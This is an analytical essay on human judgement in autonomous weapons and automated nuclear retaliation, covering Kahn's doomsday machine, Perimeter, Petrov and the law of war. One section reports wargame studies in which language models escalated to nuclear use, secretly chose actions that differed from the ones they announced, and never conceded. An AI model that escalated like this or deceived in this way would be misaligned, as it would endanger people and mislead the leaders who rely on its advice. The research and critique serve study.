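The published plans set no ratio of operators to drones. That ratio will affect human judgement more than the command's rank or budget will. A commander who receives 10,000 drones and 200 trained operators will have to let software choose targets, have operators approve targets in groups, or leave most of the drones on the ground.

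### An enemy who exploits restraint

An opponent who knows an armed force's rules can exploit them. In October 2016, the United Nations human rights office reported that Islamic State had seized thousands of families around Mosul to use as human shields. In March 2003, US commanders said that Iraqi fighters near Nasiriyah had pretended to surrender and then opened fire. Soldiers who have seen friends attacked this way may be slower to accept later surrenders.

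Software makes the problem worse if its rules are rigid. Suppose planning software rejects every strike that would kill more than five civilians. An enemy who learns the limit can protect a radar with six hostages. The rule then endangers people who would otherwise have stayed at home, and the radar keeps guiding missiles at aircraft.

That supports a weaker constraint when the rule goes beyond what the law requires, the enemy is using it to protect something that will kill more people, and a looser rule would remove the reason to take hostages. Replacing the fixed number with a commander's decision might remove that reason. But some opponents want the hostages to die, because the pictures will win them recruits and sympathy abroad. A force that loosens its rules against such an enemy does what the enemy hoped for. The attacker still owes the hostages legal protection, whoever put them there.

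To guard against false surrender, the armed force could keep a second munition overhead when a white cloth makes the first break off, while a person watches the crew leave the radar and walk to an agreed place. A crew that faked surrender would then gain only a few minutes.

Checks need not cover every case if the enemy cannot predict them. Suppose a radar crew that fakes surrender gains one point if the trick works and loses four if a check exposes it, compared with abandoning the radar. If the probability of a check is *p*, faking is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*) − 4*p* is above zero, so checking slightly more than one case in five is enough to deter it. Inspections should be unpredictable while protection always remains predictable. A munition that ignored one white cloth in five at random would also discourage tricks, but it would kill people who were genuinely surrendering and give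 others a reason to fight on.

When enemies exploit restraint, that is mostly an argument for more human judgement. People can notice that the same crew surrendered yesterday, or that a supposed hospital has an antenna on its roof, while a fixed rule responds to a surrender signal or hospital marking the same way each time.

### Reluctance, blame and terror

Armies have long tried to reduce soldiers' reluctance to kill. The American historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in battle. Later historians found little support for his figures, but the US Army took the problem seriously and changed its training. Gordon Johnson of the US Joint Forces Command told The New York Times in 2005 that robots are not afraid and "don't forget their orders". These efforts aim to overcome fear and hesitation, which can get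 soldiers killed, and are not evidence of a wish to commit crimes.

After Heinrich Himmler watched a mass shooting near Minsk in August 1941, the SS developed vans that killed people with exhaust gas, partly to spare the men who had been doing the shooting. Rulers also have reason to fear that their own troops will refuse orders. In August 1991, a KGB special unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Machines that obeyed every order would remove that risk. No public document shows that a government has bought an autonomous weapon for this purpose, so the motive is still an inference for current systems.

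One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender to *+972* said that "the machine did it coldly" and that this made the work easier. This anonymous first-hand account is evidence that software can reduce hesitation, but it does not prove that the army adopted Lavender for that reason.

Another alleged motive is to spread blame. Küsters and Conradie argue that loosely governed AI can serve as a "responsibility sink" for people who would otherwise answer for wrongful deaths, and that companies selling such systems also benefit when accountability is diffuse. They infer this motive from who benefits, and cite no order or memo in which an official states it. Software could instead make responsibility easier to trace, because a system that logs each recommendation and the name of the officer who approved it leaves better evidence than most artillery batteries do. Critics would have stronger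 reason for suspicion if an armed force bought such software and chose not to keep the logs.

Terror against civilians is well documented, but it does not require removing human judgement. In May 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews had hunted civilians for months in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, mainly to spread terror. It classed the killings as crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on screen and chose to attack them. Weapons that involve no judgement after launch can also terrorise a city, as Germany showed in 1944 with its V-1 flying bombs, which killed more than 6,000 people in Britain.

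Onboard target selection could let such a campaign grow, because it would no longer need a willing pilot for each victim. This is a forecast, since the Kherson inquiry concerned people who flew drones by remote control.

### The race with rivals

Even a government that dislikes autonomous weapons may fear that a rival will use them first. The most direct American statement of this concern is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, the same memorandum that required "any lawful use" terms in contracts. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and "therefore speed wins". He told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system does what people intend. The strategy does not define the term or set a limit on how imperfect alignment may be.

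Hegseth gave instructions for new commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and called for officials to treat risk trade-offs as if the country were at war. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board seems able to waive the directive's reviews, although the strategy doesn't mention the directive or human approval of strikes. In June, NSPM-11 also directed agencies to speed up their use of AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*.

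Militaries have a sound argument for moving fast. Forces in Ukraine have had to change their drones repeatedly as the enemy found countermeasures, and an army that takes three years to approve an update may send its soldiers to war with weapons that no longer work. CSIS adds that Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. But CSIS recommends experimenting in training and exercises that the United States controls, which is compatible with keeping limits on weapons in war.

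Rivals' known policies are mixed. In the Geneva talks, Russia has opposed new binding law and argued that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that this control need not be direct. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not on their development. In a 2022 paper, it called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they have several properties at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch. Few weapons that an armed force would want to buy fit that description. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain.

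American planners can't count on Russian or Chinese restraint. But neither government has announced that it will let machines choose human targets without approval, and their vague policies are weak evidence of secret programmes. Chinese officers can read the American strategy and draw the same alarming conclusions about the United States.

Whether rivals must race to drop a limit on military AI depends on how much they lose by keeping it. Suppose a state gains 3 points if it alone drops the limit and loses 4 if only its rival does. If both drop it, each loses 2 through accidents and escalation, and if both keep it, each scores zero. Each state then does better by dropping the limit, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept it. Now suppose that a state that drops the limit also loses 4 points through friendly fire, lost allies and commanders who don't trust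 the weapon. Keeping the limit is then better even if the rival drops it. Requiring human approval for a last-second missile intercept may fit the first case, while checking whether a target is a school almost certainly fits the second.

Küsters and Conradie accept that limits nobody can verify may disadvantage one side without changing the other's behaviour. Verification is hard because two systems with identical chips and code can behave differently after different training. They suggest starting with easier measures, such as reports of AI targeting errors, modelled on the 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies reported dangerous encounters. States at war would have strong reasons to hide such errors. Küsters and Conradie also argue that democracies should keep human control whatever their rivals do, because their duty to avoid killing civilians remains even if an enemy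 kills civilians.

### Limits fixed before launch

People can exercise judgement before they launch a weapon, by limiting where it may attack, for how long and what kind of target. The weapon then needs no radio link, so jamming cannot remove the limits. The limits add no delay during the attack, and one officer can set them for hundreds of munitions. This answers much of the argument that speed, jamming and large numbers of weapons require less human judgement. It also weakens the argument from competition, because a rival gains little by dropping limits that hardly slow anyone down.

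Suppose a crew wants to send a radar-hunting munition to an empty stretch of coast, where a civilian vehicle passes once every ten hours on average. If vehicles arrive at random, the chance that at least one enters during the search is about 3% for a 20-minute search and about 63% for a ten-hour search. The crew can make a real judgement about the shorter search, but an officer who approves the longer one is approving an attack in circumstances that nobody can foresee.

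Tight limits on where and for how long a munition may attack can let targets escape. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can leave a box three kilometres across in less than five minutes, after which the munition must not attack it. A mistake in drawing the box also affects every munition that uses it, so a second officer should check the box before launch. This takes minutes, even if the box covers 200 munitions.

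Limiting a weapon to certain types of target is useful when civilians own nothing similar, as with air-defence radars or incoming missiles. This limit is much weaker for a drone like the Hornet if it selects trucks by itself. The Russian army moves ammunition on the roads around Mariupol, but those roads also run past a city full of civilians, and a truck carrying bread may look the same from above as one carrying ammunition. An operator could confine such a drone to a military road with no other traffic. Where no such road exists, a person needs to see the truck before the drone attacks it, and the drone should abandon the attack if it loses its link to the operator.

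## Automatic retaliation as a deterrent

Nuclear strategists have imagined a machine that would retaliate without waiting for a person, because a person might decide not to. A warship's automatic gun also fires without waiting, but because a person would be too slow. The strategists' machine is meant to disregard human judgement, on the argument that an enemy has a stronger reason never to attack if it knows that nobody can call off the retaliation.

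### Why a leader might not retaliate

If a surprise attack destroyed a country's main cities, a surviving leader might decide not to fire back, because doing so would kill millions more people without saving those already dead. The threat of retaliation may not deter an attacker who expects that decision.

The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One solution is precommitment, which means binding oneself to a future action so that others believe it will happen. Schelling's best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This works only if the other driver sees it happen and can still steer. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither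 can avoid a fatal crash.

Some threats are credible without precommitment. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that nobody imagined Churchill had recalculated the costs before he said the British would fight on the beaches. People expect a country to defend its own territory, even when defence is hopeless. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was a different kind of decision, because a government can sincerely threaten to go to war for an ally and then change its mind. Precommitment therefore adds less to a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own cities than to a threat made on behalf of an ally.

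Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountaineers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the other may not believe the threat. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, both are more likely to fall by accident, and the second may give in. A retaliation system that might go wrong can give a government leverage in the same way, although its own people share the danger.

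### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a $10 billion device, buried thousands of feet underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors across the United States and trigger it if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*.

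Kahn wrote that, apart from problems such as coding errors, the machine seemed the ideal deterrent to a direct attack. But he argued that nobody should build it, because if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. Giving leaders a switch would not solve the problem, because no country would want to pay billions to give a few individuals that much power over the world.

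Kahn also considered using the machine against lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of forbidden acts and threaten to blow up the world if the Soviet Union committed one. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own list. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, since the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side's machine.

According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first four and badly on the last two. Being inexorable also makes it uncontrollable, so engineers could not make it more controllable without giving up some of that claimed advantage.

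Stanley Kubrick borrowed the machine for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, as Daniel Ellsberg, another former RAND analyst, recounts in an excerpt published by WTTW. In the film, the Soviet leader installs the machine before telling anyone about it, and a rogue American commander sets it off. A precommitment cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it.

Kahn thought a less extreme version, the "Homicide Pact Machine", was more dangerous in practice because some people no longer found it bizarre. If deterrence failed, it would automatically lead to both countries being destroyed, each by the other's weapons. This is much closer to what a real automatic retaliation system would do.

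### When automation adds deterrence

A simple model shows when such a machine would change an attacker's decision. All the numbers in it are illustrative. The attacker gains *V* if the victim does not retaliate and loses *L* if the victim does. If the attacker believes that the probability of retaliation is *r*, the expected value of attacking is:

(1 − *r*)*V* − *rL*

The attack is not worthwhile if this is below zero, which happens when *r* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *L*). With *V* = 10 and *L* = 990, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%.

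A leader would therefore deter an attacker who thought the chance of retaliation was only one in ten. Replacing that leader with a machine that always retaliates would raise *r* from 10% to 100% without changing the attacker's decision. Automation adds deterrence only if the attacker thinks the chance of human retaliation is below the threshold.

The threshold is higher for some attackers.

| Attacker's situation | *V* | *L* | Retaliation needed to deter |
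|---|---|---|---|
| Has little to gain and nearly everything to lose | 10 | 990 | More than 1% |
| Expects to destroy most of the victim's missiles first | 10 | 90 | More than 10% |
| Believes the victim is about to attack anyway | 500 | 500 | More than 50% |

In the last case, *V* is large because the attacker hopes to avoid the blow it expects, and *L* is smaller because the attacker thinks it will suffer heavily whatever it does. Reliable automatic retaliation could affect its decision here. But frightened leaders in a crisis may stop weighing probabilities in this way, and the machine could be one of the things that frightens them.

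The case for automating retaliation is strongest when an attack could kill everyone who would order it. Suppose an attacker believes that a surprise strike has a 99.5% chance of killing them all, and that retaliation is certain if any survive. The chance of retaliation is then 0.5%, half the 1% threshold. A machine that works nine times in ten would raise that chance to at least 90%.

In *America Needs a 'Dead Hand'* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave the United States too little time to respond before a first strike cripples its command system, and that the country might therefore need an automated response based on AI.

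But governments can also keep the threat of retaliation credible by delegating launch authority to other people. If a surviving officer has a 20% chance of retaliating after the leaders die, the total chance of retaliation in this example is about 20%, far above the threshold. Schwartz and Horowitz note that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. British prime ministers write sealed letters for submarine commanders to open if an attack has destroyed the government. An officer with delegated authority could launch without cause, but delegation leaves a person able to notice that something is wrong. Submarines also reduce the need to launch quickly because an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them in a first strike.

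### The cost of false alarms

A machine that always retaliates when it detects an attack will also retaliate after a false alarm. Suppose, again for illustration, that a false alarm serious enough to trigger a launch occurs once in 100 years on average. If such alarms occur at random, the chance of at least one in 50 years, and therefore of an automatic system starting a nuclear war by accident, is 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or about 40%.

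If people review the alarms and catch 95% of the false ones, one gets through every 2,000 years on average, and the chance of accidental war over 50 years falls to about 2.5%.

In this example, the automatic system causes about 0.95 more accidental wars per century than a system with human review, or about one more every 105 years. If accidental and deliberate wars are equally bad, automation reduces the danger only if it prevents deliberate attacks that would otherwise happen more often than that. A government that faces a smaller risk of attack would make itself less safe by automating its retaliation.

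The rate of false alarms depends on what triggers a launch. In November 1979, a training scenario ran on live American warning computers and appeared as a Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. A machine that launched on a warning of incoming missiles would have been dangerous both times. One that waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory, like Kahn's, would not have launched either time, though a terrorist bomb or an accident with the country's own weapons might still trigger it.

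The 95% figure is also a guess. People caught these false alarms, but there were too few to establish a rate. If reviewers caught only 70% of serious false alarms, they would still catch four in a row about 24% of the time. And if they had missed one and a nuclear war had followed, nobody would be in a position to study the failure.

### Testing whether automated threats work

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more believable. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack his forces with missiles or strike aircraft. Participants first read an ambiguous threat and then an explicit nuclear one. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected such an attack.

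In the first study, of 800 members of the British public, participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated, and 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. A second study, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that the computer had the final say. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on support for defying Putin was no longer statistically significant.

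The researchers then surveyed 117 members of Parliament. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the explicit threat was automated, so automation did not make the threat noticeably more credible to them. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about an unfamiliar system or thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down.

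These results show that automation may have some coercive value, but they come from a survey. In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this, since it could secretly keep an override and an enemy could not safely inspect the code. Members of the public also put the risk of accidental launch about 13 percentage points higher under automation.

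In the experiment, the automated threat protects an invasion. Precommitment can help an aggressor keep what it has seized as well as help a victim deter an attack. If both sides adopt it, then like two drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown away their steering wheels, neither can back down.

### Perimeter and the people in the bunker

The real system closest to Kahn's machine is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War and Western writers often call "Dead Hand". As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, leaders would first switch the system on. It would then use radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it would check for a working communications link to the leadership, and if there was none, it would transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

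That last step made Perimeter semi-automatic. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system, but the Soviet Union did not adopt one. If the bunker crew launched the command rockets, the rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, told Hoffman that an officer in the bunker might refuse to launch, since destroying the other half of the world would make no sense. Yarynich said he would not have launched either.

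The crew therefore weakened the threat in theory, but judging by the model, this probably mattered little. An enemy would have had to be almost certain that the crew would refuse before the chance of retaliation fell below 1%. The crew also provided a final check in case the system's sensors were wrong.

The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, and Western readers learned of it mainly after the Cold War. It could not have worked as Schelling's steering wheel if the Americans did not know about it. Nicholas Thompson wrote in *Wired* in 2009 that the Soviets also built it to restrain their own leaders. A leader who received an unclear warning could turn on Perimeter and wait, confident that the country could still respond if the attack proved real. Without it, the leader might have felt forced to launch within minutes.

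This is a better argument for automation than Kahn's, because the system would give people more time to judge. It also favours switching the system on only in a crisis. If a fully automatic system with the false-alarm rate used above were active for a total of six months in 50 years, it would add about a 0.5% chance of accidental war. But false alarms may be more likely in a crisis, when forces are moving and people expect an attack. If they were ten times as frequent, the added risk would be about 5%.

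In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. Outsiders do not know what sensors and software it now uses, or whether its crew still has the same role. In July 2025, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online argument with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Trump did not back down, but one exchange of insults proves little about deterrence.

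### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the warning centre, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. He later said that he did not expect a first strike to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

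Petrov knew how a country would probably start a nuclear war, which the satellite software did not take into account. A programmer could have added a rule to ignore attacks with fewer than ten missiles, but only after thinking of this particular error. An enemy who learned of the rule could also have avoided triggering the alarm by launching fewer than ten missiles.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning too, so it is not certain that he prevented a nuclear war. The outcome also depended on who was on duty. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders.

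If Perimeter worked as Soviet officers described, it would not have launched on the night of Petrov's false alarm, because no bomb had exploded. His case is therefore strong evidence against launching automatically on a warning, but weaker evidence against a system that waits for explosions and the loss of the leadership.

People made a terrible mistake in the same month. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet intelligence was also using a computer program to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and that the program's bias contributed to a dangerous Soviet alert over a NATO exercise that November. People can usefully check a machine only if they have separate information and do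 not share its errors.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces might use a language model to advise leaders in a crisis, though no serious proposal would give one authority to launch nuclear weapons. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the leaders of eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs included nuclear attacks. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to be safe or follow instructions.

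These models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Part of the problem may also have been how the researchers used the models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes users can make substantially reduced escalation in the same kind of game.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three later models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

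At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the simulation's random accidents escalated. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

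Nuclear threats and attacks often failed to make the other side back down. The opponent reduced its escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Two copies of Claude that each considered the other highly credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, which suggests that a more credible threat does not always produce a calmer opponent.

The results are weaker evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear war in reality. The rules rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and a player who gained enough of it won outright. No humans played the same game for comparison. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with statistical confidence, and the companies have since released newer models.

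GPT-5.2 won none of its games against other models when there was no fixed deadline, partly because it held back. With a deadline, it won 75% and used nuclear weapons in every game. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But a model whose restraint depends on details of the scenario is unsuitable as a doomsday machine even by Kahn's criteria, because an enemy has to know in advance what will trigger it. A simple sensor and a fixed rule would make a clearer threat, but they could not distinguish a false alarm like Petrov's from a real attack.

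### Pledges and law on human control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, these four countries have policies that limit AI and automation in nuclear command. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, has not joined them, and neither have the other four nuclear-armed states.

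The 2024 statement is useful because China and the United States agreed on it despite their rivalry. But it is a political commitment with no inspections or penalties. It would rule out a fully automatic launch system, though a system like Perimeter could arguably comply if an officer in the bunker made the final decision. It also sets no limits on AI that detects missiles or recommends a response.

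American law is similarly limited. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act passed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also covers weapon safeguards and the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The provision was in force in December 2026, but it states a policy without prohibiting anything. It creates no penalty and does not forbid spending on an automatic system. It also refers to decisions by the president, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a system designed to work after the president is dead.

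Congress could write a clearer ban. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), which summarizes her March 2026 proposal, argues that some military decisions must remain under human control whatever the merits of using AI. NSPM-11, the June memorandum, requires military AI to be controllable and to respect the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), but a president can replace such a memorandum without Congress's approval.

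AI is more likely to enter nuclear command through warning systems than through the launch decision. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) explains that American warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, check and present information, which could reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that the work is already under way without adequate safeguards and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

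A president could keep full authority over a launch and still base the decision on a false warning. Petrov could compare the satellite alarm with radar reports and his own idea of what an attack would look like. Designers can preserve that check by showing each sensor's data separately, instead of combining it into a single score, and by keeping at least one source of warning independent of the AI.

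## Legal objections to designs that disregard judgement or civilians

Few binding rules limit AI in nuclear command, but detailed law governs attacks with other weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether that law forbids designs that disregard human judgement or civilian life, or forbids only certain uses of them.

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Turkey have not. They must still obey the older treaties they have joined, and customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them.

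| Rule in the protocol | What it requires | Does it apply to the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51 | No attacks on civilians, no indiscriminate attacks, and no attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Yes, as custom |
| Article 57 | Constant care, and feasible precautions by those who plan or decide on attacks | Yes, as custom, though states dispute some details |
| Article 40 | No order, threat or policy that there be no survivors | Yes, as custom and under the 1907 Hague Regulations |
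| Article 41 | No attacks on people who have surrendered or are defenceless through wounds or sickness | Yes, as custom and under older treaties |
| Article 36 | A legal review of every new weapon | Only as US policy |
| Article 1(2), the Martens Clause | Protection by custom, humanity and public conscience where treaties are silent | Yes, through older treaties, but its effect is disputed |

The largest legal gap for states that have not joined Additional Protocol I is that they are not bound by Article 36, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), a statement to the expert group in Geneva by the United States, a non-party, describes such reviews as "a good practice". The Pentagon has required them since 1974, but a defence secretary can change that policy.

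The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon long denied that customary law included this presumption, but in July 2023 it revised its law-of-war manual to require something similar. A classifier that has only the labels "fighter" and "civilian" must assign one of them to every ambiguous figure, and if it labels them all fighters, it reverses the presumption. A better design would add an "uncertain" category and hold fire on anyone in it.

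### The radar munition under these rules

Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not aim at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, or cannot limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. A munition that homes in on military radars does not break this rule merely because it has no camera. But if it also homes in on the navigation radars of fishing boats, launching it over a fishing ground would be indiscriminate. The ICRC gives the similar example of a weapon set to attack troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it.

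When a munition is not designed to account for civilians, its crew must make the whole proportionality assessment. The crew can lawfully launch if they know about an apartment block near the target, estimate the harm and reasonably conclude that it would not be excessive. Launching without checking breaches Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, even if all the residents are away.

The assessment is harder when the crew do not know where the munition will strike. Suppose the radar is equally likely to be at any of five sites. Four are in empty fields, and the fifth is beside the apartment block, where a strike would kill ten residents on average. The expected toll is two deaths, which a commander might accept for a valuable radar. The ICRC does not allow this averaging. It says users must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, wherever it happens and whatever triggers it. If ten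 deaths would be excessive, the crew must exclude the fifth site from the search area.

The ICRC is more flexible about military advantage. An armed force that sends several loitering munitions against radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system may assess each strike in light of what the whole attack would achieve. It may not do this for unrelated strikes during the same flight.

A munition with no abort raises a problem under Article 57, which requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once they can see that the target is wrong or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The duty covers only what is feasible, and artillery shells have no abort either, so the lack of one does not make the munition unlawful everywhere. It can make a particular attack unlawful if the attacker could have used a weapon that can be called off, and doing so would have reduced the danger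 to civilians. The ICRC argues that an armed force cannot excuse a missing precaution by pointing to the weapon it chose if another weapon would have made that precaution feasible. This is the most persuasive legal objection to designing out human intervention, because without it a state could escape the duty by buying weapons that cannot be called off.

The soldier with the white cloth has little legal protection if the munition is diving on the radar. Article 41 forbids making him the object of an attack, but the object here is the radar. Article 51's proportionality rule mentions only harm to civilians. Some lawyers argue that attackers must also weigh incidental harm to soldiers who are out of combat, but the text does not say so.

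A version of the munition that targeted soldiers by their shape and body heat would be much harder to defend legally. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of combat. A crew that launched the munition an hour earlier might argue that they could not have recognised that a soldier was out of combat because they could not see him. The ICRC answers with Article 40, which forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. It argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness, especially in swarms, may breach this rule because such weapons can be expected to attack many people who are already out of combat.

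Artillery cannot recognise surrender, and few lawyers would call an ordinary barrage a denial of quarter. But gunners can stop firing when an observer reports white flags, whereas a swarm with no link to its crew would keep selecting individual people as targets. So the ICRC's argument is strong against a swarm that seals off a trench for hours, but weaker against a single munition launched into a firefight.

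States disagree about what signals surrender, which would be a problem for anyone designing a system to detect it. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk.

### Effects, use and human judgement

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States compared a weapon's software to a rocket engine. It argued that whether the engine burns solid or liquid fuel makes no legal difference, because the law governs how people use the rocket. The submission also cites the expert group's 2019 conclusion that humanitarian law imposes duties on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". On this view, a munition, like a rifle, does not need to be able to assess proportionality.

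The argument has humanitarian force. If munitions that follow a fixed rule killed two civilians in every 100 strikes, and crews who deliberate over each strike killed six, using the crews would mean four more civilian deaths per 100 strikes. The United States argues that humanitarian law may encourage the use of autonomous weapons when they are more precise, and that new bans could leave armed forces using cruder weapons that endanger more civilians.

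It also distinguishes judgement from control, because an operator can control every function and still approve strikes by reflex. Conversely, a US Air Force system briefly takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, but it does what the pilot would want.

The ICRC agrees that the duties belong to people, but concludes from this that people must assess each attack in its context. It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same movements whatever his motive, but he remains protected if he means to sell the weapons for himself, and may be a lawful target during the theft if he is stealing them for the enemy.

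The wording of the protocol supports the ICRC on one important point, that good results alone cannot make an attack lawful. Article 51 forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and in 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. A careless crew can therefore breach the law even if nobody is hurt, and a crew that took care can comply with it despite killing people whose presence nobody could have foreseen. A weapon's record is evidence of what its crew should expect, but they still have to consider whether the place they are attacking resembles the places where the weapon was used before.

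The protocol does not explicitly require a person to judge each target at the moment of impact. The United States points out that armed forces have used systems such as Aegis and Patriot for decades without legal controversy about their ability to select targets. The ICRC draws a narrower conclusion from the same practice, because these weapons have mostly attacked missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under supervision. The practice is good evidence that states accept machine selection under those conditions, but it does not show much about whether they would accept a munition that searches for trucks in a city.

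Lawyers also disagree about when an autonomous attack begins. If it begins when the sensor finds a target, there may be nobody present to make the required assessment. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon. That person is then responsible for the assessment, but must foresee every relevant change until the weapon stops searching.

The United States accepts that some designs are unlawful. With six allies, including Britain and Japan, it has proposed draft articles that would prohibit designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, spread terror among them, or conduct attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm. "Invariably" sets a very high threshold. The last prohibition would not cover the munition with no camera, because it could attack a radar in an empty desert without harming anyone.

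The proposed articles are stricter about use. Combatants may rely on autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence, taking account of how well the function should perform, how urgent the situation is, and what alternatives exist under "customary military practice". In the apartment block case, this test could lead to the same result as the ICRC's approach, because a crew with time to choose a recallable munition would struggle to justify one that cannot be aborted. But if armed forces stopped buying recallable munitions, customary practice would offer fewer alternatives and the test would become easier to pass.

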